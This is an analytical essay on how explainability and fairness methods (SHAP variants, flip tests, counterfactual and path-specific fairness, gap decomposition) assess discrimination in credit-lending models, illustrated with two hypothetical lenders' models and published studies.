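How an attribution method divides credit among correlated features changes which lending model looks worse. The next table shows the average absolute score for group membership across all 2,000 applicants, using all three features, including the rent-payment record.

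| Model | Interventional score for group | Conditional score for group | Outcome gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 0 | 0.15 | 60 percentage points |
| Model B | 0.15 | 0.06 | 12 percentage points |

Conditional SHAP would make an auditor more worried about Model A, which reverses the order that interventional scores give.

Model B's average conditional score is low because two effects partly cancel out. Group-1 applicants are more likely to live in Z=1, where approval is harder to get, but the model favours them within that postcode. A group-1 applicant in Z=1 with a rent record therefore has a conditional score of +0.08 for group, compared with +0.25 under interventional SHAP. The average conditional score can thus be low even when a model explicitly uses a protected attribute. The 120 group-0 applicants whom Model B refuses despite their rent records still have strongly negative scores,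 at about −0.34 each.

Interventional SHAP is better than conditional SHAP for checking whether a model uses the protected attribute, but it misses proxies. If a model used pregnancy but not sex, interventional SHAP would give sex a score of zero. Conditional SHAP would give sex some credit, but it would also do that if the model used income, which is linked to sex much more loosely. The conditional score does not show whether a proxy is "inseparably linked" to a protected characteristic or why the lender chose it.

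Neither version measures whether the lender was justified in using postcode. Model A's scores would be the same whether people in Z=1 defaulted twice as often as people in Z=0 or equally often. Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that explanations produced after training cannot certify that a decision process is fair without causal assumptions.

### The background population as a comparator

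A SHAP score also depends on a background population, the set of cases that the method compares with the case it explains. Janzing and colleagues observe that asking how far an input is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead. Auditors often specify this by giving the software a sample of data, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about fairness.

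Model A's decision depends only on postcode. For the group-1 applicant in Z=1, interventional SHAP therefore attributes the whole difference between the model's output and the background average to postcode.

| Background population | Average approval rate | Her score for postcode | Her score for group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All applicants | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Group 0 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Group 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
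| Residents of Z=1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Her postcode's attribution is −0.80 when she is compared with group 0, but only −0.20 when she is compared with other members of group 1, most of whom Model A also refuses. The difference is the outcome gap of 60 percentage points. If an auditor compares her only with her neighbours, there is no difference in outcome to explain, because Model A refuses all of them.

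A lender could therefore make postcode look unimportant by choosing group 1 as the background, and the calculation would still be correct. Under the commentary to Regulation B, US lenders have a similar choice of comparison group when they select reasons for refusing credit.

Choosing a background resembles a court's choice of comparator. If the CJEU in *CHEZ* had compared customers only within the mainly Roma district, it would have found no disadvantage, because everyone's meter there was mounted high up. Using only residents of Z=1 as the background hides the effect of Model A's postcode rule in the same way.

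A court has to explain why the people it compares are in a comparable situation, and the parties can challenge its reasons, whereas SHAP accepts any background. Group 0 as a whole is also a poor comparator for a claim of direct discrimination against the applicant, because most of its members live in the other postcode. A court would look for someone whose situation was comparable apart from ethnic origin, such as a group-0 resident of Z=1, whom Model A also refuses.

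In court, the result of the comparison can determine whether there is a disadvantage for the lender to justify. By contrast, changing the SHAP background population changes how much weight postcode appears to have in one decision, but the interventional score for group stays at zero for Model A whichever population the auditor uses.

### Why retraining can reverse a ranking

Auditors often use attribution scores to rank features, for example to see whether a suspected proxy matters more than income. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that such rankings face a limit when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. No ranking can have all three of these properties:

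- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model being explained gives the first a higher score.
- It is stable if it stays the same when the developer retrains the model.
- It is complete if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features in a correlated group, one model in the class gives the first a higher score and another gives the second a higher score. Suppose one credit model relies more on income and another more on the ratio of debt to income. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it puts income first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second.

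The proof is a few lines long, and Caraker and colleagues have checked it with the Lean proof assistant. The result depends on the Rashomon property, which they show holds when the two features are symmetric in the data, training involves chance, and neither the training process nor the type of model favours one feature. Each ranking of the two features then has a probability of one half. Correlation alone is not enough, because a feature that predicts repayment much better than one it is correlated with may rank first every time.

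Caraker and colleagues derive a result about proxy audits from this. Suppose an auditor flags a credit model if postcode, a proxy for ethnicity, ranks above income. If the two features are collinear and about equally important, a single trained model has roughly a 50% chance of being flagged. Two auditors who examine separately trained models would reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

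Two auditors who applied exact calculations to the same deployed model and data would get the same ranking, and it could be faithful. But chance affects which model the training process produces. This undermines a general statement such as "this lender's modelling process relies on postcode more than income" when the auditor has seen only one model.

Switching to conditional SHAP does not generally solve the problem. The theorem also applies to conditional scores if the correlated features have equal causal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal structure. Unequal effects can make a ranking stable, but the paper's results conflict on how unequal they must be. At a correlation of 0.9, one set of results shows no reversals once the effects differ by 0.2, while another shows a 48% reversal rate at the same difference.

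### How often rankings change in practice

Caraker and colleagues looked for unstable rankings in 77 public datasets. They trained 20 models on each using XGBoost, a popular method, and examined pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. They found at least one unstable pair in 52 datasets (68%), including 93% of datasets with 20 or more features and 35% of those with fewer. These were benchmark datasets, so the results don't estimate how often lenders' models have the problem.

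In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, 43.2% of refused applicants got a different main reason for refusal depending on which of 25 models the researchers used. The most common switch was between salary and bonus. But in a dataset of 32,581 LendingClub loans, no correlated pair was unstable. Age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important, so the models agreed in ranking age higher.

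Some of the measured instability came from the test design. In a breast cancer dataset, 37% of feature pairs were unstable when the researchers calculated scores on different test cases for each model. The figure fell to 23% when they used the same test cases throughout. XGBoost produced identical rankings every time when they turned off its random sampling and kept the data the same, but a small change to the data may still reverse such a ranking.

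### Averaging over many retrained models

The proposed remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. An auditor trains at least 25 models with different random seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP score in every model, and then averages those scores across the models. Interchangeable features receive roughly equal scores. The lender does not have to change the model it uses for decisions.

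In a German credit dataset, one pair of features switched order of importance in 40% of comparisons between single models. Caraker and colleagues report no switches after averaging 25 models. In a Taiwanese credit card dataset, correlated pairs switched 4% of the time on average with 25 models, but two monthly bill amounts still switched 16% of the time. The least stable pair in the breast cancer data switched about 30% of the time. The reported rate for that pair fell to zero with 50 models, but the researchers had trained only 50, so they may have had just one average to compare with itself. Their formula suggests that the pair needs about 120 models.

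Outside auditors may find the method impractical because it requires the lender's training data and software as well as the finished model. The average also describes what the training process tends to produce, whereas the lender used one particular model to refuse the applicant. Caraker and colleagues suggest that a lender could name income and the debt ratio jointly as reasons for refusal when they are tied. That could conflict with Regulation B, which requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually used. If the deployed model relied on income alone, the debt ratio would be a false reason, even if other models often used it.

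Stable scores also don't settle whether a model is fair. Suppose the lender whose file contains both postcode and nearest branch retrains its model many times, and half of the resulting models approve applicants by postcode and half by branch. Interventional SHAP gives a score of 0.50 to whichever feature a model uses and 0 to the other, so each feature averages 0.25, while group membership scores 0. These averages are a stable and accurate description of the training process. But every model approves 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1, and the auditor still has to decide whether the lender can justify that difference.

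## Flip tests and causal explanations

In a flip test, the auditor compares each applicant with a copy who differs only in the protected attribute, and checks whether the decision changes. The test needs no background population, and its result is easier to read than a Shapley score, but it relies on an assumption about what should stay the same. If belonging to a group affects where people live, the same applicant in another group might also have had a different postcode.

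### Changing only the group field

To test the lending models, the auditor picks an applicant, changes her group, leaves her postcode and rent-payment record alone, and runs the model again. Model A passes for all 2,000 applicants because it never uses the group field. Model B fails for the 600 applicants who live in Z=1 and have a rent record. If their group were changed, the 480 in group 1 would lose their loans and the 120 in group 0 would get loans. Model B passes for the other 1,400 because its decisions about them do not depend on their group.

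Researchers also run this kind of test on employers. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which economists sent out CVs with randomly assigned names. The economists could not change an applicant's race, so they changed the name as a signal of it. CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

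### But-for causation

The flip test closely resembles a legal test for causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered whether an employer who fires someone for being gay acts "because of" sex. The Court applied a but-for test. In the passage that Mossé and colleagues quote, it explains that a court should change one factor and ask whether the result would have been different. If an employer fires a man who is attracted to men but would have kept a woman who is attracted to men, the man's sex is a but-for cause of his firing.

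The flip test is therefore good at showing whether a recorded attribute changed the decision for someone whose file was otherwise the same. In the EU, the flipped copy can serve as a hypothetical comparator in a direct discrimination claim, and the 120 group-0 applicants whom Model B refuses would have strong evidence of less favourable treatment. In a US disparate treatment case, the same result would show that group membership affected the decision, but the claimant would still have to prove intent.

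Passing a flip test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Suppose a hiring model rejects anyone whose file records a pregnancy. If an auditor changes only a pregnant applicant's sex, the file still records the pregnancy and the model still rejects the applicant. The model passes the test, although under *Dekker* its rule is direct sex discrimination. The test also cannot detect that a lender chose to use a postcode because of who lives there, and it does not measure the unequal effects that matter for indirect discrimination.

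An auditor who compares only final decisions can also miss some direct effects. Suppose a lender approves scores of 600 or more, and changing an applicant's sex raises her score from 550 to 580. The lender refuses her either way, so she has not shown but-for causation, even though her sex lowered her score. Comparing scores as well as decisions would reveal this effect. It can matter in US employment cases, because the federal statute also lets claimants show that sex was a "motivating factor" alongside others.

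### A current tool for flip tests

*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that searches for contrastive explanations under conditions the user sets, for example that an applicant's age may rise but not fall. The tool works directly on decision trees, and on other models through a surrogate tree. To look for bias, the researchers fixed every feature except one or two sensitive ones and checked whether the prediction could still change. They ran this test on 1,000 people from a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

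| Attributes allowed to change | Decision tree: predictions that could change | Surrogate for an XGBoost model: predictions that could change |
|---|---:|---:|
| Race | 0% | 0% |
| Age | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| Sex | 12.0% | 4.8% |
| Age and sex together | 17.5% | 10.1% |

In the last column, the figure for age and sex together is larger than the sum of the two separate figures. So for at least 11 of the 1,000 people, changing both attributes reversed the prediction, although changing either one alone did not. An auditor who flipped one attribute at a time would have missed these cases.

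State and colleagues treat a changed prediction as prima facie evidence of direct discrimination that calls for further investigation. They note that the law lets a claimant shift the burden of proof because the firm usually holds most of the relevant information. They also state that their test does not cover proxies or indirect discrimination, so the zeros for race do not show that the models treat racial groups equally in any wider sense.

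The surrogate disagreed with the XGBoost model on about 5% of cases. Varying sex or age changed the surrogate's predictions in roughly as many cases, so some of these changes may not occur in the original model. An auditor could check by running the altered files through the XGBoost model. The decision tree's results depended on its size. Varying sex alone changed no predictions in a tree with three levels of questions, but changed 11.5% in a tree with four.

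### If group membership affects postcode

The flip test holds postcode fixed. Suppose landlords in the city turn away members of group 1, so that group membership affects where people live. An applicant whom Model A refused might then ask what would have happened if she had belonged to group 0 all along.

We cannot answer this from the approval data, because nobody observes the same person growing up in both groups. A common approach is to assume that changing an applicant's group would not change her rank, u. Ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a lower rank means a greater tendency to live in Z=1. To match the data, group-0 applicants live in Z=1 if u is at most 0.2, and group-1 applicants if u is at most 0.8.

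A refused group-1 applicant lives in Z=1, so her u is at most 0.8. As a member of group 0, she would live in Z=0, and Model A would approve her, if u were above 0.2. The probability is:

$$P(u>0.2\mid u\le 0.8)=\frac{0.8-0.2}{0.8}=0.75$$

Model A passes the flip test for this applicant, but she would have had a 75% chance of getting the loan if she had belonged to group 0. Other assumptions that fit the same data give different probabilities.

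| Assumption about postcode | Chance that a refused group-1 applicant would have been approved | Group-1 applicants who would gain a loan | Group-1 applicants who would lose one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Group does not affect it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicants keep their rank | 0.75 | 600 | 0 |
| Applicants get a fresh draw from group 0's postcodes | 0.80 | 640 | 40 |
| Applicants' ranks reverse | 1 | 800 | 200 |

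If group membership explains the whole difference in postcodes, 0.75 is the lowest chance that the data allow. The last three rows each have a net gain of 600 loans, which corresponds to the outcome gap of 60 percentage points. An auditor can therefore estimate the average effect of group membership without assuming anything about ranks, but cannot tell any particular applicant what would have happened to her.

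The first row is also a serious possibility. Children usually get both their ethnicity and their first neighbourhood from their parents, so the two can be correlated without one causing the other. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) raises this problem for race and argues that the causal models in common use often cannot capture the correct counterfactuals. Conditional SHAP attributes part of Model A's decisions to group membership because of the correlation alone, whereas a causal calculation requires the auditor to justify an assumption about what causes the correlation.

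### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva turned this kind of reasoning into a fairness standard in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A model is counterfactually fair if its decision about a person would have had the same distribution had she belonged to another group, after allowing for everything that group membership would have changed. For an applicant in group 1 with features x, the condition is:

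$$P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow 1}=1\mid X=x,G=1)=P(\hat Y_{G\leftarrow 0}=1\mid X=x,G=1)$$

Ŷ is the decision, where 1 means approval, and the arrow marks the group that the calculation assigns to the applicant. For a group-1 applicant with Z=1, Model A gives 0 on the left side and, if applicants keep their rank, 0.75 on the right side.

The condition applies to individuals because an average can hide effects that cancel out. The lender described earlier approves applicants from group 0 who have a rent record and applicants from group 1 who don't. The average effect of group membership is zero, but changing any applicant's group would reverse the lender's decision about her.

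*Counterfactual Fairness* accepts that its method needs untestable assumptions and presents making them explicit as an advantage. If experts disagree about the causal model, a developer can require a decision rule to be approximately fair under several models at once. That may be demanding, since a lender would have to stop using postcode to satisfy every row of the table above.

### Declaring which causal paths are acceptable

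Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of group membership against the model, including effects that a court might let a lender rely on. Path-specific methods count only some of these effects. An analyst draws a causal diagram, marks each path from the protected attribute to the decision as acceptable or unacceptable, and measures the effect along the unacceptable paths.

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses the usual example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments; it arose because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into. An analyst who marks the causal path through choice of department as acceptable will look only for a direct effect of sex on admission. One who thinks schools had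 steered girls away from certain subjects may mark that path as unacceptable and reach the opposite conclusion from the same figures.

In the lending example, group membership can affect the decision directly, as in Model B, or through postcode. The table below assumes that applicants keep their rank and that group membership does not affect rent records.

| Paths that count as unfair | Decisions that would change under Model A | Decisions that would change under Model B |
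|---|---:|---:|
| Only the direct path | 0 of 2,000 | 600 of 2,000 |
| Both paths | 1,200 of 2,000 | 720 of 2,000 |

The first row is the ordinary flip test. Adding the path through postcode makes Model A the worse of the two, although neither model passes. The calculation cannot determine whether that path is acceptable. In an EU court, the lender would have to argue that it is objectively justified, with evidence about repayment that the diagram does not contain.

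### Removing an attribute without strengthening its proxies

Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) argue in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* that path-specific methods have another weakness, because they don't limit how much influence a model may send along a path once someone has marked it as acceptable. A bank allowed to use postcodes for a legitimate reason could give them far more weight than that reason supports, as in redlining.

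A model can learn to do this without anyone intending it. Suppose the lender's clerks used to approve everyone in group 0 and refuse everyone in group 1, without looking at postcodes. The lender deletes the group field and trains a model on these decisions. In Z=0, 80% of applicants belong to group 0, so the model learns an approval probability of 0.80. In Z=1 it learns 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.50, the result is Model A. The clerks discriminated directly by group, and deleting the field made the model use postcode instead. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra call this induced discrimination.

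Their remedy is to keep the protected attribute during training and remove its influence afterwards. The developer first trains a model on all the features, so that the model has no need of a stand-in. The developer then calculates each applicant's prediction once for every group and averages the results, weighting each group by its share of the population:

$$\hat y_{\text{fair}}(x)=\sum_g P(G=g)\,\hat y(x,g)$$

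When trained on the clerks' data, the full model learns that only group membership affects the decision. It predicts 1 for any applicant treated as a member of group 0 and 0 for the same applicant treated as a member of group 1, so the final model gives every applicant 0.50. Postcode doesn't affect this score because it didn't affect the clerks' decisions. The lender must then find another basis for choosing borrowers, since these past decisions contain no lawful one.

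The method assumes that any influence the other features had in the full model was legitimate. It leaves Model A unchanged because Model A does not use the group field. In Model B, it gives everyone in Z=1 with a rent record a score of 0.50. If the lender approved half of them by lottery, group 0's approval rate would rise from 80% to 86% and group 1's would fall from 68% to 44%. The direct discrimination would be gone, but the adverse impact ratio would drop from 0.85 to 0.51.

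When a feature results from discrimination, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra recommend applying the method twice, first to that feature and then to the decision. For example, a lender might first correct applicants' salaries for unequal pay. But someone still has to judge which features need correcting, and the researchers warn that a firm could skip that step, by accident or on purpose, and present its model as fair.

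### Tests of the method

Grabowicz and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data in which past decisions depended on two ordinary features and a protected attribute. As they increased the correlation between the attribute and one of the features, a model trained without the attribute relied more on that feature. Their method kept the feature's influence close to its level in a model trained with the attribute, and produced a smaller gap in favourable decisions than deleting the attribute did.

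They then tested the method on three standard datasets, on reoffending, credit risk and income. It removed the protected attribute's influence and largely preserved the influence of the two features most correlated with that attribute. Most of the rival fairness methods produced smaller gaps between groups, but they were less accurate, and they either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of correlated features. Which result is better depends on the standard of fairness, and many of the rivals did better under demographic parity.

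A follow-up paper, *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu, 2023), chooses the weights in the average to minimise prediction error instead of using population shares. It proves that with enough data and a suitable model, this recovers the non-discriminatory decision rule, up to a constant. The proof assumes that past discrimination was additive, meaning that it raised or lowered everyone in a group by the same amount. If clerks had penalised group 1 only in certain postcodes, the guarantee would not apply.

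The test on celebrity photographs was the most informative because the researchers knew the correct labels. The task was to recognise blond hair. To simulate discrimination, the researchers relabelled half of the blond men in the training data as not blond, then trained an image model on the result. Without any record of gender, the model picked up gender from features such as face shape and made many errors on blond men. For their own method, the researchers added coloured marks to the photographs to indicate gender, trained the model, and averaged its predictions over both marks. The resulting errors and gaps between groups came close to those of a model trained on the correct labels.

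On ordinary datasets about reoffending and credit, the improved method performed only about as well as deleting the protected attribute. The method's developers ran all these tests themselves, and the 2022 experiments compared only simple logistic models. There is good evidence that deleting an attribute can strengthen its proxies, but weaker evidence about how much a real lender would gain from the improved method.

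### Can a person's sex or race change on its own?

All these methods treat the protected attribute as something separate that an analyst can vary. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is a mistake about what sex and race are. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To isolate the effect of sex, a causal model must allow an analyst to change one causal link and leave the others intact. This property is called modularity.
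2. Modularity makes sense only if sex would mean the same thing after such a change.
3. Some supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category. In the Berkeley case, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics, and that people expect them to, is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society.
4. Changing those patterns therefore changes the category, and no effect of sex "on its own" is left to measure.
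5. So an analyst cannot decide whether a practice discriminates by separating the direct effect of sex from its indirect effects.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend the third premise by imagining an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. That would be irrational and perhaps cruel, but it would not be wrong in the way sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social significance. If society began to steer people with attached earlobes towards some careers and away from others, rejecting them would become a different kind of act. They conclude that sex discrimination is a distinct wrong because of the social patterns that causal diagrams show as effects of sex.

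Despite this objection, anyone can still change the group field in Model B's software, and the 120 refused applicants in group 0 still have a complaint. The objection does more to weaken the claim that Model A's pass on the flip test shows equal treatment. If living in Z=1 is part of what it means to belong to group 1 in that city, then switching a Z=1 resident from group 1 to group 0 changes more than one detail about the applicant. The objection's weak point is its third premise, because Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give no test for which features are part of a category and which merely result from it.

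Defenders of causal methods have several replies. *Counterfactual Fairness* holds that experiments like the one with names on CVs intervene on one aspect of race, for instance how an employer perceives it. Other scholars say the cause is signals of race, or any one of the features that make it up. Another option is to use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and trace a different outcome back to different background conditions. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses them to define discrimination without assuming modularity.

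Mossé and colleagues find the replies about perception, signals and single features inadequate. They accept that race may consist partly of social facts, but deny that this rules out causal claims about it. They give the example of a bird that has learned to peck at red objects. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its exact shade, so "red" and "crimson" cannot be separate causes in one model, but they can appear in two models at different levels of detail, with a rule for which shades count as red. Similarly, a less detailed model can include race, and a more detailed one its components, such as ancestry, appearance and social position. Race causes a refusal if changing the components enough to change the person's race would also change the decision.

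The analyst must state which components of group membership count. Model A passes if membership of group 1 consists only of ancestry. If living in Z=1 is also part of membership, changing a resident's group can involve moving her, and Model A may fail. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can be challenged on moral and factual grounds.

Model A also poses a problem for their solution. In its basic form, the solution requires every detailed change that amounts to the same change of race to have the same effect, just as every shade of red has the same effect on the bird. But Model A approves the 200 members of group 1 who live in Z=0 and refuses the 800 who live in Z=1. The solution allows small departures from this requirement, but Model A's departure is large.

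### Judging an unjust world by an ideal one

Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, raise an objection that would stand even if sex and race were simple traits. It draws on a debate in political philosophy about whether a theory of justice should begin by describing a perfectly just society:

1. A fairness metric starts from a picture of a fair world, for example one in which group membership makes no difference to who gets a loan.
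2. It measures unfairness as the distance between actual decisions and that picture, and developers then change the model to reduce the distance.
3. The distance does not reveal how a disparity arose, who is responsible for it or what a proposed change would do to the people affected.
4. What a decision-maker ought to do in an unjust world depends on all of these.
5. Reducing the distance may therefore be the wrong remedy, and can make an injustice worse.

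Their clearest example comes from an earlier study of admissions to a graduate programme in computer science, which Lipton co-wrote. The study examined methods that must admit men and women at equal rates without using gender. Such a method favours applicants whose other details resemble those of women, such as an interest in human-computer interaction. It therefore helps women in subfields that already have many of them but penalises women who apply to male-dominated ones such as machine learning, even though the overall admission rates are equal.

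Fazelpour and Lipton apply the objection to causal metrics too. The figure of 0.75 for Model A combines the effects of the landlords' and the lender's actions without separating their responsibility. The flip test has the opposite bias. It takes as its ideal a world in which lenders ignore group membership, so it favours Model A and counts against Model B, even if Model B's preference for group 1 was meant to offset the landlords' discrimination.

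This criticism is less damaging to causal methods than to purely statistical ones, because Fazelpour and Lipton themselves call for more causal modelling. They want models of how an injustice arose and what a remedy would do over time, as well as of how an attribute affects a prediction. A defender can add that path-specific methods at least force someone to say which influences a lender should answer for. EU rules on indirect discrimination also settle part of the question of responsibility, since they require the lender to justify its use of postcode whether or not it helped create the segregation.

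The objection is still strong against auditors who treat a causal metric as a complete standard of fairness. To choose between Models A and B on the grounds that Fazelpour and Lipton recommend, an auditor would need to know why group 1 lives mainly in Z=1, and whether the extra borrowers under Model B repay their loans or fall into debt. The auditor cannot learn either by changing fields in the lender's software.

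## Methods that explain an outcome gap or compare explanations across groups

Some explanation methods do not assume that a fair lender ignores group membership. Gap decomposition divides the difference between groups on a fairness metric, such as demographic parity, among the model's features. Explanation parity requires a model's explanations to be similar across groups. Either method can reveal a problem with Model A, even though it passes the flip test and has a SHAP score of zero for group membership.

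### Dividing the gap among features

SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial from the software's developers, sets out a simple procedure. The auditor calculates SHAP scores for every applicant, averages each feature's scores within each group, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. The differences for all the features add up to the gap between the groups:

$$\text{gap}=\sum_j\bigl(\bar\phi_{j,0}-\bar\phi_{j,1}\bigr)$$

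The bars denote averages within group 0 and group 1, and j runs over the features. The equation holds because each applicant's scores add up to her output minus the overall average.

In Model A, interventional SHAP gives postcode a score of +0.50 for anyone in Z=0 and −0.50 for anyone in Z=1. The average for group 0 is 0.80 × 0.50 − 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.30, and the average for group 1 is −0.30. The difference is 0.60, so SHAP attributes the whole gap to postcode. The table gives the results for both models in percentage points, with positive numbers favouring group 0.

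| Feature | Model A | Model B | Model B if 75% of applicants had a rent record |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Postcode | +60 | +42 | +37.5 |
| Group membership | 0 | −30 | −37.5 |
| Rent record | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcome gap | 60 | 12 | 0 |

An auditor who defines fairness as unawareness would count Model B's use of group membership against it. Here that use counts in the model's favour because it narrows the gap by 30 points. Model B refuses some people for lacking a rent record, but the rent record contributes nothing to the gap because it is equally common in both groups.

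Conditional SHAP would instead attribute 30 points of Model A's gap to postcode and 30 to group membership. Even interventional results need care, because they can attribute part of a gap to a feature that everyone in the comparison shares. Among residents of Z=1, Model B approves 60% of group 1 and nobody in group 0. With all applicants as the background, interventional SHAP attributes 45 points of that gap to group membership and 15 to postcode, because living in Z=1 lowers approval less for group 1 than for group 0.

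In the last column, two large contributions cancel out. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* proves that, in general, demographic parity does not make each feature's scores independent of group membership. It also proves that such independence does not guarantee demographic parity. Suppose income and savings each add 10 points to a credit score for half of each group and subtract 10 for the other half. In group 0, the two features either both add points or both subtract them, so everyone scores 20 above or 20 below the average. In group 1, one feature adds points whenever the other subtracts them, so everyone scores exactly the average. Each feature's scores have the same distribution in both groups, but a lender that requires 10 points above the average will approve half of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

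The tutorial decomposes average risk scores, so it could miss such a case. An auditor can avoid this by decomposing the approvals instead, as in the table.

### Where the standard comes from

The tutorial leaves the choice of metric to the user and notes that it depends on the applicable law and on value judgements. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) likewise calls it a matter of ethical values. The choice can determine whether there is any gap to explain. In the earlier example of a lender that predicts every repayment correctly, the approval rates of 90% and 70% are a gap of 20 percentage points under demographic parity, but there is no gap under equalised odds.

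A decomposition also cannot establish whether a feature's contribution is justified. The tutorial simulates 10,000 loan applicants whose true risk of default does not depend on sex, then understates women's incomes in the data. The model therefore rates women as riskier, and the decomposition correctly attributes the gap to reported income. But SHAP's developers point out that it would give the same result if women really earned less. A lender should correct a reporting error, but if the difference in income is real, it is harder to decide how far the lender may rely on it.

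Errors in the recorded outcomes are harder to trace. In another simulation, the developers hid some of the women's defaults. This produced no gap until they added a shopping score correlated with sex, and the decomposition then attributed the gap to that score. When they also gave the model each applicant's sex, the decomposition attributed the gap to sex instead, which suggested that the default records were wrong. The lender would use the model that includes sex only for diagnosis.

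Amri-Jouidel and colleagues add a statistical test of whether a feature contributes differently to each group's outcome. They also distinguish two ways a feature can widen a gap. Income might raise approval rates for both men and women, but more for men. Reducing its influence would narrow the gap by lowering both rates. If marital status instead raised men's approval rate and lowered women's, reducing its influence would raise the rate for women.

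The decomposition is closest to the first step of a disparate impact or indirect discrimination claim. Finding that Model A's whole gap comes from postcode would help a US claimant identify the practice responsible.

### A test of lending tools

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in US finance. Almost all participants at regulated lenders said they had to test their models for discrimination, but how they did so varied widely. To prevent disparate treatment, lenders review each input, and some keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. They measure disparate impact mainly for high-risk models, such as those that approve or price loans. The interviews took place before the CFPB deleted the effects test.

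*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, updated in July 2023, tested whether the tools lenders can buy or download find the real sources of a disparity. The research organisation FinRegLab ran the study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford, using credit bureau records for just over 600,000 Americans who applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012. The records did not include race, so the researchers inferred it from names and locations, then compared Black and Hispanic applicants with non-Hispanic white applicants.

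The researchers trained four models to predict serious delinquency. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features each, while an XGBoost model and a larger neural network used 652. With cut-offs chosen to target a 5% default rate among approved applicants, the adverse impact ratios ranged from 0.66 to 0.81.

The study compared 11 tools, some from technology companies and some open-source. Each tool listed the ten features it found most responsible for the disparity.

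- Six tools used SHAP, including two that compared the groups' average scores as in the tutorial.
- Two combined a feature's correlation with race with another measure of its importance to the model, such as LIME.
- Three did not measure the feature's importance to the model. One of these looked only for the features that best predicted race.

Nobody knew the true causes of the disparities, so the researchers compared the listed features with randomly chosen ones. In the reweighting test, they resampled the data until a listed feature, such as past bankruptcies, had the same distribution in both groups. For XGBoost, equalising one listed feature raised the adverse impact ratio by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. Equalising the top three raised it by 0.24, compared with 0.10 for random features. In the single-feature tests, the listed features outperformed random ones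 98% of the time for the SHAP tools, 88% for the LIME-type tools and 19% for the tools that ignored importance.

The results were much weaker when the researchers changed the ten listed features directly and kept everything else unchanged. In the logistic regression, the average ratio improved from 0.57 to 0.84. In XGBoost, it worsened from 0.63 to 0.51, although the changes were meant to favour minority applicants. A different measure, the standardised gap in average predictions, improved slightly for XGBoost, from 0.57 to 0.51.

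The reweighting test is easier to pass because it also changes every feature correlated with the one under test. People with many bankruptcies, for example, tend to have other defaults too. Suppose the lender's file again records each applicant's nearest branch, with one branch per postcode. Equalising branches across the two groups would also equalise postcodes and remove Model A's whole gap, even though Model A never uses the branch. The reweighting results are therefore good evidence that the tools find features associated with a disparity, but weaker evidence that the model relies on those features.

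### Dropping features or searching for a fairer model

The companies were then asked to use their findings to produce less discriminatory models. Two recommended retraining without the features most responsible for the disparity. For XGBoost, the better of these proposals reduced the disparity but also greatly reduced accuracy, and the worse one reduced accuracy without improving fairness. The likely reason is redundant encoding among the hundreds of remaining features.

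Three automated methods did much better. One, which the research team built, penalised the gap in average predictions during training. Another combined a similar penalty with adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to detect group membership from the main model's predictions and adjusts the main model to prevent this. The third tried many combinations of features and settings without using race, so that a compliance team could compare the results.

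Before the search, the XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants at a fairly generous cut-off. The three methods' fairest alternatives raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and white approvals by 2, 0 and 8 points. The alternatives also approved more people who later defaulted, and the false approval rate for minority applicants rose by 7, 8 and 16 points.

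The improvements largely held on a second dataset in which the share of minority applicants was nearly 30% instead of about 20%. In a further search on the new data, companies that did not receive information about race still found comparable alternatives that were only slightly less accurate. This matters to lenders who fear that using race to build a fairer model could count as disparate treatment.

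The evidence against dropping features is persuasive but limited. It comes from a few proposals, which the researchers applied mechanically to models that had not gone through a lender's usual fairness reviews. The data provider also hid the names of some features, so the companies could not use much knowledge of lending. A lender's staff might do better by replacing a suspect feature with a more relevant one. The automated methods also depend on a chosen standard, since none was best for every model and fairness metric.

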